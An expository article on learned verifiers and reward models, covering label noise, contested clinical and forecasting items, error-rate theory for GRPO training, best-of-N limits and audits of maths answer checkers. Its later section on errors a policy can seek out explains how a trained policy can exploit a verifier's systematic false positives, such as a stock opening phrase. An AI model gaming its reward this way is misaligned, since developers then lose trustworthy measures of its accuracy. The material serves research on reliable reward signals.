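# How learned verifiers perform where correctness is noisy, contested or deliberately obscured

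## What a learned verifier is and what its training labels assume

A learned verifier is a model trained to judge whether another model's answer is correct. It takes a question and a proposed answer, often with the working written out, and outputs a score between 0 and 1 that developers read as the probability that the answer is right. Most learned verifiers are language models with some further training. Most of that training has used mathematics, because a maths problem usually comes with a stored answer that determines whether an attempt counts as right, while much of law, medicine and forecasting has no such answers.

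Developers can use the score to choose among answers by sampling N answers to a question and keeping the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-N. They can also use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which shifts the policy (the model that writes the answers) toward answers that score highly. A third use is grading a finished set of answers, such as a model's answers to a benchmark. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested both selection and training on grade-school math problems. Training with the verifier's rewards raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1%, and selecting among the trained model's answers raised it to 89.1%.

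### From one word problem to a trained scorer

The standard method for training a verifier comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which also introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps to solve. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. Each person gets 6 of the 96 cookies, so the answer key for the problem is 6.

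To build a verifier, Cobbe and colleagues first trained a language model briefly on the problems so that it could produce plausible solutions. They then sampled 100 solutions to every training problem and labelled each one by its final number alone. Three invented solutions to the cookie problem illustrate this labelling. One works through the steps above, ends at 6, and gets the label "correct". Another leaves out the four batches, divides 24 by 16, ends at 1.5, and gets "incorrect". The last adds the 4 and the 2 that appear in the question, ends at 6, and also gets "correct", even though its reasoning is wrong.

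The researchers then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the labels of these solutions. By default, it made a prediction after every token (a word or piece of a word) instead of once at the end. This was harder to learn at first but eventually worked better. At test time, the researchers sampled 100 new solutions to each problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest. With a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier, this method slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate solutions.

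Cobbe and colleagues also found that a verifier much smaller than the generator still helped a good deal. They took this as a hint that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse cues and do not check the solution thoroughly. Accuracy rose with the number of sampled solutions up to about 400 and then fell. They attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly, which a wider search eventually finds.

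### Outcome, process and generative verifiers

The verifier just described is an outcome verifier (papers say "outcome reward model", or ORM): it gives one score to a whole answer. It gets its labels from a comparison of each final answer with the answer key. The usual training loss is binary cross-entropy. For a label y, which is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", and a score r, the loss is

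L = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)].

Under cross-entropy, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 if the label is 1 and about 2.3 if the label is 0, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Cobbe and colleagues used squared error instead and found that cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

If the model cannot tell a group of training answers apart, it gives them all the same score r. If a share q of them carry the label 1, this loss averages −q log r − (1 − q) log(1 − r) over the group, which is smallest when r equals q. Squared error is smallest at the same point. A well-trained verifier therefore estimates how often answers like this one were labelled "correct". Whether that is also the probability that the answer is correct depends on the labels.

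A process verifier (process reward model, or PRM) applies the same loss to every reasoning step and then combines the step scores. Its labels come either from people who read the steps or from an automatic procedure that replaces them. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to mark the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that was false or that had to be undone before a correct solution could be reached. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) did this at a much larger scale, with about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

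Human labels are expensive, so Wang and colleagues replaced them with sampling. They had a model finish the solution eight times from each step and counted the step as good if at least one attempt reached the stored answer. A good step is therefore one from which the right answer is still reachable, and it can be false if a later mistake happens to lead to that answer. They acknowledge that this definition introduces some noise but report that the verifier still trains well.

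A solution's score also depends on how its step scores are combined. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities, while Wang and colleagues took the lowest. For a solution with ten steps, each scored 0.95, the product is about 0.60 and the minimum is 0.95.

Both kinds can be discriminative, outputting only a number, or generative, writing out a check in words before the verdict. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, started with a simple version. They trained a language model to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" with the right word, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. The loss is the usual one for language models, the negative log probability of the target text, which is binary cross-entropy again if the model puts all its probability on "Yes" and "No". In the fuller version, the verifier writes a critique first, and they averaged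 the probability of "Yes" over 32 separate critiques.

In most of this work, another language model writes the critiques used to train a generative verifier, and developers keep only those whose final verdict matches the known label. Zhang and colleagues point out that a random guess matches half the time, so a bad critique can easily pass this filter. They improved the critiques by showing the model that wrote them a solution that reached the correct answer, and they withheld that solution from the verifier during training. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets out all four combinations of outcome or process with discriminative or generative verifiers. It distinguishes these from the judge, a general language model that is only prompted to do the checking.

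### Verifiers with and without a reference answer

In the cookie problem, the labelling rule had access to the reference answer, 6, but the trained verifier did not. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write a reference-free verifier as R(q, r) and a reference-based one as R(q, gt, r), where q is the question, r the response and gt the reference answer ("ground truth"). A reference-free verifier has to work out whether 6 is right, while a reference-based one only has to decide whether a response such as "half a dozen each" means the same as 6. A good result on one task is therefore poor evidence about the other, but papers use the word "verifier" for both.

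Comparing an answer with a reference is the easier job, but it still involves judgement. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, where whether the two count as the same answer depends on the question and the scoring rule. Some questions also have no reference answer. Yan and colleagues left proofs and open-ended questions out of their benchmark, which covers numbers, expressions, multiple choice and short strings. At least two people judged each response on the remaining items, and another annotator settled any conflict, so every item received one verdict, which is sensible for arithmetic. Where no reference answer exists, developers sometimes use a rubric instead, which is a list of weighted criteria.

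### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier can accept an incorrect answer or reject a correct one. Suppose a developer chooses a cut-off, treats every score above it as acceptance, and runs the verifier on 1,000 answers whose true status is known. The counts here are invented:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Answer is incorrect | 80 | 320 | 400 |

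The false positive rate is the share of incorrect answers that the verifier accepts, here 80 out of 400, or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects, here 60 out of 600, or 10%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, use these definitions. Subtracting both rates from one gives a summary figure called J, here 0.7. A stricter cut-off usually lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate.

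A developer can't judge how far to trust an acceptance from these two rates alone, because that also depends on how many answers were correct to begin with. In the table, 80 of the 620 accepted answers are wrong, about one in eight. If the questions were harder and only 100 of the 1,000 answers were correct, the same verifier with the same rates would accept 90 correct answers and 180 incorrect ones, so two thirds of the accepted answers would be wrong.

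Cobbe and colleagues give examples of both errors in the 2021 paper. In one false positive, a solution subtracts 400 from the price of the wrong jewel and still scores well. In one false negative, a correct solution scores badly, possibly because the problem contains both "4 times" and "4 potatoes". They also list as a false negative a low-scoring solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning, although they remark, in effect, that the verifier was right to score it low.

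Both descriptions are fair, depending on what "correct" means. The verifier made an error if it means a correct final answer, but the label is wrong if it means valid reasoning. Gupta and Joshi similarly describe the intended reward as already a choice. An error rate therefore means little until its author has specified what a correct answer is. In the best earlier system that Uesato and colleagues compared with their own, 14.0% of solutions with the right final answer contained at least one wrong step, compared with 3.4% in their own best system.

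### What a binary label takes for granted

Training on the label for the cookie solution assumes that there is a single correct verdict, that the label records it accurately, that the answer contains enough evidence to reach it, and that nobody chose the answer to fool the verifier. Each assumption can fail separately, but all four are usually close to true for grade-school arithmetic, so papers on maths verifiers rarely state them.

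SVAMP, another collection of elementary word problems, has a question about someone with 14 bags of cookies, 28 cookies and 86 candies, and asks how many bags of cookies there are. The stored answer is 2, which is the number of cookies per bag. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) use this as an example of a labelling mistake in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, since the question gives the number of bags as 14. Under the stored key, a solution that answers 14 is labelled "incorrect", while one that misreads the question and answers 2 is labelled "correct". This is noise, because any careful reader can find the right answer and the key records it wrongly.

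**A disputed clinical recommendation.** Suppose an elderly patient who took a blood thinner to prevent strokes has just recovered from a serious bleed, and a model recommends that she restart the drug now. Two experienced doctors read the same notes. One agrees and the other would wait a month, because they weigh the risk of a stroke against the risk of another bleed differently. The recommendation is a contested item, meaning that competent, careful raters give different verdicts on it. If the dataset needs one label, someone will pick one doctor's verdict or take a vote, and the resulting 1 or 0 will look the same as the label on the cookie problem.

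Noise is a wrong record of a fact, whereas disagreement, as in the clinical case, may mean that there is no single fact to record. Much machine learning practice treats both as noise, but extra checking affects them differently. If three people check a sum and each errs independently 10% of the time, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and more checkers reduce the error further. If 60% of qualified doctors would restart the drug and 40% would wait, a larger panel just measures that split more precisely. A majority label discards the minority view however many doctors are asked.

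Some disagreement among doctors is noise, caused by haste or a misread chart. Some would disappear if a clinical trial settled which policy leaves patients better off, because a correct answer existed and the doctors only lacked the evidence for it. Split votes alone do not show which of these has happened.

Even elementary maths has some contested items. *KisMATH* (2025), a study of reasoning structure, took 1,000 GSM8K problems, corrected 11 wrong answers and removed 9 questions as ambiguous. Vendrow and colleagues reviewed 300 GSM8K problems, corrected one answer and discarded 26 questions as badly written. The samples and procedures differ, so the counts are not directly comparable, but they suggest that whether a problem is classed as having a wrong answer or a bad question depends partly on the reviewer.

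Judgements about steps are less settled than judgements about final answers. The 3.4% figure from Uesato and colleagues is an average over raters. It becomes 0.0% if a mistake counts only when both raters marked it, and 6.8% if one rater is enough. They had also dropped about a fifth of their training annotations, some because the annotators agreed too little with others and some because the problem looked ambiguous. Lightman and colleagues let their labellers mark a step "neutral" when its status was unclear, and put off deciding how to count those steps. These are reasonable ways to get a cleaner dataset, but discarding ambiguous problems also means that a verifier sees few contested items in training, so training does little to determine how it behaves on them.

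A forecasting question can be low signal, meaning that the answer is right or wrong in fact but the evidence at hand barely shows which. For example, a model might answer in March that a central bank will cut interest rates by June, and give its reasons. By the end of June, anyone can record without error whether the bank cut rates, but in March the reasons are compatible with either result. Experts may even agree on the answer and all be wrong.

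Suppose 60% of forecasts that read like this one turn out right. The verifier then minimizes its loss by giving each of them a score of 0.6. Any cut-off either accepts them all, for a false positive rate of 100%, or rejects them all, for a false negative rate of 100%. The verdicts can't separate the right forecasts from the wrong ones, even though the labels are accurate and the training has worked perfectly. Only more evidence would help, such as data that the forecast left out. A similar problem arises when a model carries out a long task through many actions. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut, unlike in mathematics, and developers have to estimate it from how the task turned out.

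A false proof that 2 = 1 illustrates deliberate obscuring. Let a = b. Then a² = ab, and subtracting b² from both sides gives a² − b² = ab − b². Factor both sides to get (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b), then cancel a − b to get a + b = b. Since a = b, this means 2b = b, so 2 = 1. Every line looks like school algebra, but a − b is zero, so cancelling it is a division by zero. Whoever first wrote this knew that the conclusion was false and arranged the steps so that the bad one would look routine. The proof is wrong as a matter of fact, the label "incorrect" is accurate, and the text contains all the evidence needed to find the mistake. But the example violates the assumption that the answer came from a source indifferent to whether the verifier would accept it.

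Convincing errors also arise without anyone intending them. Zhang and colleagues print a sampled solution to a problem about streaming subscriptions that overlooks the word "each" and so charges for one service instead of two. A discriminative verifier scored it 0.999, while their generative verifier, which wrote out the calculation, scored it 0.0015. One such error in a random sample does little harm, but best-of-N selects the answers with the highest scores. If a verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, then 400 wrong answers will include at least one accepted answer about 98% of the time. Training can make the problem worse, since a policy can learn to repeat whatever earned the reward. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough to reinforce it.

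Lightman and colleagues used the same kind of search to choose solutions for human labelling. They selected solutions that their best current verifier scored highly but whose final answers were wrong, because the verifier had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. The search requires a stored final answer for comparison, so it would miss a persuasive but bad argument for a true conclusion.

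## What theory predicts when labels or verdicts are wrong

The simplest theory of verifier error uses only two numbers, the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR). It assumes that the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct, so a clumsy wrong answer is as likely to pass as a persuasive one. This strong assumption allows exact predictions about training, and the same formula covers errors in the verifier's training labels. Some of the predictions reverse when verdict errors also depend on other features of the answer.

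### The expected verdict

Let truth be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and let the verdict be 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The average verdict on incorrect answers is then the FPR. On correct answers it is the true positive rate (TPR), the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, which equals 1 − FNR. J is therefore TPR − FPR, and one line covers both cases:

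E[verdict | truth] = FPR + J × truth.

Cai and colleagues build their analysis on this relation. For the example verifier from the previous section, with an FPR of 0.2, an FNR of 0.1 and a J of 0.7, the average verdict is 0.2 on incorrect answers and 0.9 on correct ones.

Reinforcement learning on such verdicts often compares answers with one another. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the policy writes a group of answers to one question, and the training procedure subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. Answers with a positive result become more likely and the others less likely. If a share c of the answers is correct, the expected group average is FPR + Jc. Subtracting it leaves, on average,

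correct answers: (FPR + J) − (FPR + Jc) = J(1 − c)

incorrect answers: FPR − (FPR + Jc) = −Jc.

The FPR on its own has dropped out. A perfect verifier would give 1 − c and −c, so the flawed verifier gives the same signal multiplied by J. With 60% of answers correct, a perfect verifier gives +0.40 and −0.60, and the verifier with J = 0.7 gives +0.28 and −0.42. (In a group of K answers, each answer's own verdict is part of the average, which shrinks both signals by a further factor of 1 − 1/K.)

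GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, σ, which makes the gap between correct and incorrect answers J/σ. Gupta and Joshi note that scaling by J alone is therefore exact only without this division. The difference matters most on hard questions. If half the answers are correct, the gap with the verifier above is about 70% of the gap with a perfect verifier. If 5% are correct, it is about 36%, because false positives cause most of the variation in the scores.

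### When J is positive, zero or negative

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned the gap into an equation for how training changes a policy. Let p be the share of wrong answers that the policy gives to a question, t the training time and η the learning rate. Then

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)².

Everything after the minus sign except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the share of wrong answers rises or falls. The share falls toward zero if J is positive and rises toward one if J is negative. If J is zero, as with a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, the share has no tendency to change. In a coding experiment with artificially corrupted rewards, Rad and colleagues found that the direction changed at J = 0, as predicted.

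Any verifier with a positive J, even one as low as 0.3, should eventually train as accurate a policy as a perfect verifier, only more slowly. The speed also depends on the kind of error. Late in training, the share of wrong answers falls in proportion to 1/t² if the verifier makes no false negatives, but in proportion to 1/t if it makes any. The policy must also produce a correct answer occasionally, or training has nothing to reinforce.

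Training reaches the common end point only if there is no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Much training includes such a penalty, called a KL penalty, and a lower J then reduces final accuracy. If the penalty has weight β, the best balance between reward and penalty multiplies the policy's starting odds of a correct answer by exp(J/β). For example, if β = 0.25 and the policy starts at 20% correct, a perfect verifier leads to 93% correct and a verifier with J = 0.7 leads to 80%. Longer training does not close the gap. Gupta and Joshi give this as one reason why some experiments with random errors show lasting losses, while the theory without a penalty predicts only delay.

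The equation also applies to each question separately, and an average J can hide questions on which J is negative. One example is the word problem about bags of cookies, whose stored answer is 2 instead of 14. A checker that relies on this key accepts no correct answers, so its TPR is zero. If 30% of the wrong answers are 2, its FPR is 0.3 and J is −0.3. Training on this question teaches the policy to answer 2, even if J is 0.9 across the dataset. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a similar pattern in coding. Under a weak test suite with a positive average J, false positives did not grow during training, but nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable set of tasks.

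### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the error rates, the formula for the expected verdict can be turned around. Cai and colleagues call this the backward correction:

corrected reward = (verdict − FPR) / J.

With an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1, the corrected reward is 1.14 for an acceptance and −0.29 for a rejection. Correct answers receive an average of 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29, which is 1, and incorrect answers receive an average of 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29, which is 0. The corrected reward is therefore right on average, but it is noisier than the raw verdict because dividing by J also amplifies random variation. At J = 0.1, its standard deviation is ten times that of the raw verdict, and a small error in the estimated rates has a large effect.

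Their forward correction avoids the division and needs only the FNR. It weights accepted answers by FNR and rejected answers by FNR − 1, which here are 0.1 and −0.9. The average weight of a correct answer is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The average weight of an incorrect answer is 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7, or −J. Training therefore pushes the policy away from incorrect answers and, on average, neither toward nor away from correct ones. Because the probabilities of all answers add up to one, this moves the policy in the same direction as rewarding correct answers would.

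Both corrections replace the two possible verdicts with two other numbers, and the higher verdict still gets the higher number. GRPO normally subtracts the group average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel either correction by turning the new numbers back into the ordinary signal. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the corrections in place of this normalization.

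In theory, the corrections play a fairly modest role. Under the theory's assumption, the uncorrected verdicts already move the policy in the right direction on average, and J affects only the size of the update. The backward correction restores that size relative to the KL penalty. The forward correction differs from the raw verdict only by a constant, which doesn't change the average update, so any benefit must come from practical details such as small groups and limits on update size.

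### The same formula applied to training labels

Mistakes in training labels follow the same arithmetic. Let h be the true probability that answers of a certain kind are correct, and let the two error rates now describe the labels, so that the FPR is the share of incorrect answers labelled "correct". The share of all answers of this kind labelled "correct" is then FPR + Jh, and a well-trained verifier learns this share as its score.

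A developer who wants to accept answers that are more likely right than wrong needs the score that corresponds to h = 0.5, which is

FPR + J/2 = (1 + FPR − FNR) / 2.

If the two error rates are equal, this is 0.5. With random flips of 20% in both directions, answers with a 90% chance of being right get a score of 0.74, and those with a 10% chance get 0.26. The verifier is less confident than it should be, but a cut-off of 0.5 still gives the right verdicts. Because the scores lie closer together, telling two kinds of answer apart takes roughly 1/J² times as many labels, or about 2.8 times as many at J = 0.6.

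Unequal error rates move the best cut-off. If a strict checker never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 40% of correct ones at random, J is again 0.6, but the best cut-off is now 0.3. A developer who keeps the usual 0.5 accepts an answer only if its true chance of being correct exceeds 83%, and discards many answers that are probably right. If the checker is instead too lenient, with an FPR of 0.3 and no false negatives, a cut-off of 0.5 accepts answers with as little as a 29% chance of being right.

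Best-of-N does not have this problem because it uses no cut-off. As long as J is positive, FPR + Jh rises with h, so the answer with the highest score is still the one most likely to be correct.

### Errors that follow features of the answer

Label errors can change the order of a verifier's scores if the error rate differs between kinds of answer. Suppose a maths policy writes its final answers as either decimals or fractions, and that 80% of the decimals and 60% of the fractions are correct. A checker rejects every wrong answer and accepts every correct fraction but, because of rounding, rejects half of the correct decimals. It therefore labels 40% of the decimals and 60% of the fractions "correct", and a verifier trained on these labels scores fractions higher, although the decimals are more often right.

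The checker's overall rates look respectable, with an FPR of zero and an FNR of 29%, which give a J of 0.71. More labels would not help, because they would only make the scores of 0.4 and 0.6 more precise. Random errors occur at the same rates in both kinds of answer and so preserve their order, but this error always lowers the score of decimals.

In policy training, Cai and colleagues show that such errors add a covariance term to the average update. The term measures whether, among equally correct answers, acceptance correlates with features that training can make more common. If it does, the policy moves toward those features regardless of correctness, and using larger groups only makes the estimate of that movement more precise. Cai and colleagues suggest treating it as a warning sign if superficial cues, such as a stock phrase, predict the verdict.

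### A 60–40 split among raters

The formulas so far assume that each item has a correct answer, but a contested item may not have one. The patient recovering from a bleed may be such a case, with 60% of doctors in favour of restarting her blood thinner now and 40% against.

If each training label comes from one randomly chosen doctor, 60% of the labels on recommendations like this are 1, and the verifier learns a score of 0.6. If each label records the majority view of three random doctors, about 65% of the labels are 1, and the verifier learns a score of 0.65. If each label records the majority view of all doctors, every label is 1, and the verifier learns a score of 1. The way a developer collects labels therefore determines what the score means. When labels record the majority view of all doctors, a recommendation that 51% of them accept gets the same score as one that 99% accept.

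If 60% of doctors accept an item and 40% reject it, no verifier can agree with a randomly chosen doctor more than 60% of the time. A verifier that accepts with probability v agrees with probability 0.4 + 0.2v, which reaches its maximum of 0.6 when the verifier always accepts. A result of 60% on a set of such items could therefore come from a verifier that models the doctors perfectly or from one that accepts everything.

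Corrections for noise can erase a minority view if the developer classifies it as error. Suppose a developer treats the majority view as the truth and the minority view as random error at a rate of 40% in both directions. Then J is 0.2, and the backward correction turns an average label of 0.6 into (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.2 = 1. The developer can't tell from the 0.6 whether treating the minority view as error was justified, because a forecast that comes true 60% of the time would get the same score.

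Even if a verifier keeps the score of 0.6, a policy trained on it may not preserve the disagreement. Suppose the 40% who reject restarting would all accept waiting a month. Advice to restart then scores 0.6 on average, and advice to wait scores 0.4. The gap acts like a J of 0.2 in Rad and colleagues' equation, which, without a KL penalty, leads to a policy that always recommends restarting.

### How far to trust an accepted answer

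J determines the size of the training signal, but precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, also depends on c, the share of all answers that are correct:

precision = TPR × c / (TPR × c + FPR × (1 − c)).

| | Half of the answers are correct | 5% of the answers are correct |
|---|---|---|
| TPR 0.9, FPR 0.2 (J = 0.7) | 82% | 19% |
| TPR 0.5, FPR 0.01 (J = 0.49) | 98% | 72% |

If a verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, about 82% of the answers it accepts are correct when half of all answers are correct, and about 19% are correct when 5% of all answers are. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR/FPR, here 4.5, and those odds start very low on a hard question. The stricter verifier in the table rejects half of all correct answers and has a lower J, but it multiplies the odds by 50. It is much better for selecting answers to hard questions, so a developer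 who ranks verifiers by J alone may pick the wrong one.

Drawing more samples does not get around this limit if the verifier only accepts or rejects. Best-of-N then has to pick at random among the accepted answers, and Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance that the pick is correct. If a is the chance that the verifier accepts a random answer, and a pick is impossible when it rejects all N, then

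chance of a correct pick = precision × (1 − (1 − a)^N).

On the hard question, a is 0.235. The pick is correct 17.8% of the time with ten samples and 19.1% with a hundred, although a hundred samples include at least one correct answer 99.4% of the time. More sampling doesn't change the proportion of accepted answers that are correct.

The limit imposed by false positives is easy to miss in trials with few samples. Iyengar shows that false positives lower a verifier's chance of picking a correct answer by at most N × FPR, where N is the number of samples and FPR is the false positive rate. With an FPR of 1%, the loss is at most 5 percentage points for five samples, but for a hundred samples the bound is 100 points, which guarantees nothing.

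Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already described this ceiling for programs checked by unit tests. They also found that when wrong answers do harm, the best number of attempts is often below ten, even if computing is free, because the questions that need many attempts tend to be hard ones, where precision is low. On the hard question above, if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts is zero.

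Repeating the check can raise the ceiling if the verifier's errors are independent across checks. A majority of three independent checks raises the TPR from 0.9 to 0.97 and lowers the FPR from 0.2 to 0.10, which lifts precision on the hard question from 19% to 33%. Repetition changes nothing if the verifier accepts the same wrong answers every time, and it can even do harm. Suppose the FPR is 0.2 because a third of wrong answers are each accepted in 60% of checks and the rest never are. A majority over very many checks would accept all of that third, and precision would fall to 14% even if the majority accepted every correct answer. Iyengar's general condition is that repetition lowers the ceiling if it multiplies the FPR by more than it multiplies the TPR. Real language-model judges met this condition on MATH-500, a set of competition problems where a third of the wrong answers were each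 accepted by at least six of eight judges, but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### Graded scores and the strict end of the ROC curve

A verifier that outputs a graded score can do better, because best-of-N then chooses among the accepted answers by score. The gain depends on the ROC curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR for every cut-off. The strictest cut-offs, which accept almost nothing, lie near the point where both rates are zero.

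The main result comes from Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*. As N grows, the winning answer comes from ever higher scores, so only the strict end of the curve matters. If s is the slope of the curve where the FPR reaches zero, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches

s × c / (s × c + 1 − c).

This is the precision formula with the slope in place of TPR/FPR. With 5% of answers correct, a slope of 4.5 gives the same 19% as before and a slope of 100 gives 84%. If some correct answers score higher than every incorrect one, the limit is 100%. If the highest scores all go to incorrect answers, the slope and the limit are both zero. In Iyengar's version of the result, for a judge that gives whole marks from 0 to 10, the limit is the share of correct answers among those that receive the highest mark it ever gives.

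A developer can learn little about this corner of the curve from trials with few samples. The gain from one sample to two depends only on the area under the whole curve, which is the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any finite range of N, the number of samples, two verifiers can have almost the same accuracy within it, yet one approaches 100% and the other zero as N grows further. Their experiments showed a milder version of this on one grade-school problem, where several verifiers gave nearly identical results up to three samples and then diverged.

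They also show that if a higher score always means a higher chance of being correct, best-of-N accuracy on a question never falls as N grows. Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy drop beyond about 400 samples, which suggests that, on at least some problems, their verifier's top scores were less reliable than the scores just below them.

### Errors that a policy can seek out

The verifier's precision limits the accuracy of best-of-N, while the equation of Rad and colleagues predicts that training with any positive J eventually removes all wrong answers. Both results are correct under different assumptions about the verifier's errors. In the training equation, every wrong answer has the same 20% chance of acceptance each time it is scored, so it earns 0.2 on average, compared with 0.9 for a correct answer. Dorner and colleagues assume that the verifier gives the same answer the same score each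 time. One fifth of the wrong answers then always earn the full reward, so the reward does not push training to remove them. They prove that, as the KL penalty shrinks, the best policy for such a verifier approaches the original policy restricted to accepted answers. On the hard question, that policy would be right 19% of the time, rather than the 100% that the training equation predicts.

Most discriminative verifiers return the same score for the same text, so the more pessimistic result is more likely to hold on any single question. But a policy trains on thousands of questions. If the wrong answers a verifier accepts have nothing in common, the policy can't learn a general way to produce them, and their effect across questions may be close to that of random noise. The danger is greatest when these answers share a feature that the policy can reproduce.

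If a verifier accepts every answer that opens with a certain stock phrase, training can reduce its J to 0 without changing the verifier. For example, the phrase might at first open 10% of the policy's right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, while the verifier's overall TPR and FPR are the familiar 0.9 and 0.2, giving a J of 0.7. Answers with the phrase get the highest reward whether or not they are correct. Once the policy always uses it, the verifier accepts every answer, so both rates are 1 and J is 0. The rates measured before training were accurate only for the answers the policy wrote then.

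Rad and colleagues allow error rates to drift, but they say that their equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment, so it does not predict the drift. Gupta and Joshi consider this the largest gap in the theory, since no equivalent analysis yet covers group-relative training when errors depend on the answer and the policy can exploit them. Such an analysis would need at least two quantities that J leaves out: how often the policy already produces the feature that triggers acceptance, and how much extra reward that feature brings.

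## Audits of the answer keys and checkers already in use

The theory takes error rates as given, but researchers have started to measure them in mathematics and code, where labels should be cleanest. Some audit the answer key, which may contain wrong answers. Others audit the checker, usually a program with fixed rules that checks whether a new answer matches the one in the key. Answer keys and checkers of this kind are not learned verifiers, but they help produce the labels that learned verifiers train on, so their mistakes can end up in the training data.

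### Rewriting a stored answer

To measure a checker's false negative rate, people normally have to decide which of the rejected answers were correct. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoids this by constructing answers whose correctness is already known. The method takes a stored answer, such as the fraction 1/2 written in LaTeX, and changes its form but not its value, for instance by adding a full stop or a line break. The checker then judges the rewritten answer against the original, and any rejection is a false negative. Rewrites that do change the value, such as adding 1 to a number, test for false positives in the same way.

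Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 stored answers, of which about 3,000 came from existing maths datasets and the other 2,000 were synthetic. Four checker configurations returned 307,420 verdicts. Two of the configurations are settings of math-verify, a Hugging Face library. The third tidies up both strings and compares them, and the fourth is a cascade that compares the text, then the numerical value, then the algebra.

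| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Without synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 57.5% |
| math-verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| String comparison | 95.2% | 87.8% |

Xin describes the inputs as identical, but scored each configuration only on the forms it is supposed to handle, so the number of rewrites per checker varied from about 23,000 to 31,000. The two best checkers also swap ranks when the synthetic answers are excluded. The gap of about 26 points between math-verify's two settings is more robust, so a reported accuracy can depend heavily on a setting that papers rarely mention.

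Most of the rejections had little to do with mathematics. In the LaTeX setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and adding a full stop after 1/2 was enough to turn an acceptance into a rejection. The cascade accepted every equivalent rewrite except those for which it returned no verdict. If a training program gives zero reward for a missing verdict, the effect is the same as a false negative.

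The cascade also produced false positives. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, so it accepts 10,001 when the stored answer is 10,000, and would accept anything within 100 of a stored answer of one million. Xin tested it on answers that were off by one. It rejected all 1,081 with a stored answer below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with a stored answer of 10,000 or more, so the average false positive rate of 16% describes neither group.

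The acceptance rates in the table are shares of rewrites, and models do not produce every kind of rewrite equally often. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues tested a rule-based checker on real answers to MATH-500 and found that it rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones. Gupta and Joshi also cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5% were correct. Because the 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, it is not directly comparable to the 10.4%, which is a false negative rate.

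These errors depend on features of the answer, as the rounding error did in the earlier example of decimals and fractions. A verifier trained on such labels might learn to score answers lower for ending in a full stop. Xin did no training, so this remains a prediction.

### Test items chosen from disagreements

Answers in more advanced mathematics, such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions, can be written in many equivalent forms. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the stored answer was −4ni and a model wrote −4in. The rule-based check failed to match them because the order of the symbols and the typeface of the i differed.

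Principia VerifyBench is a test set built to compare checkers on such answers. Math-verify agreed with the human labels on 5.95% of the items, while o3, an OpenAI model prompted to judge equivalence, agreed on 94.05%.

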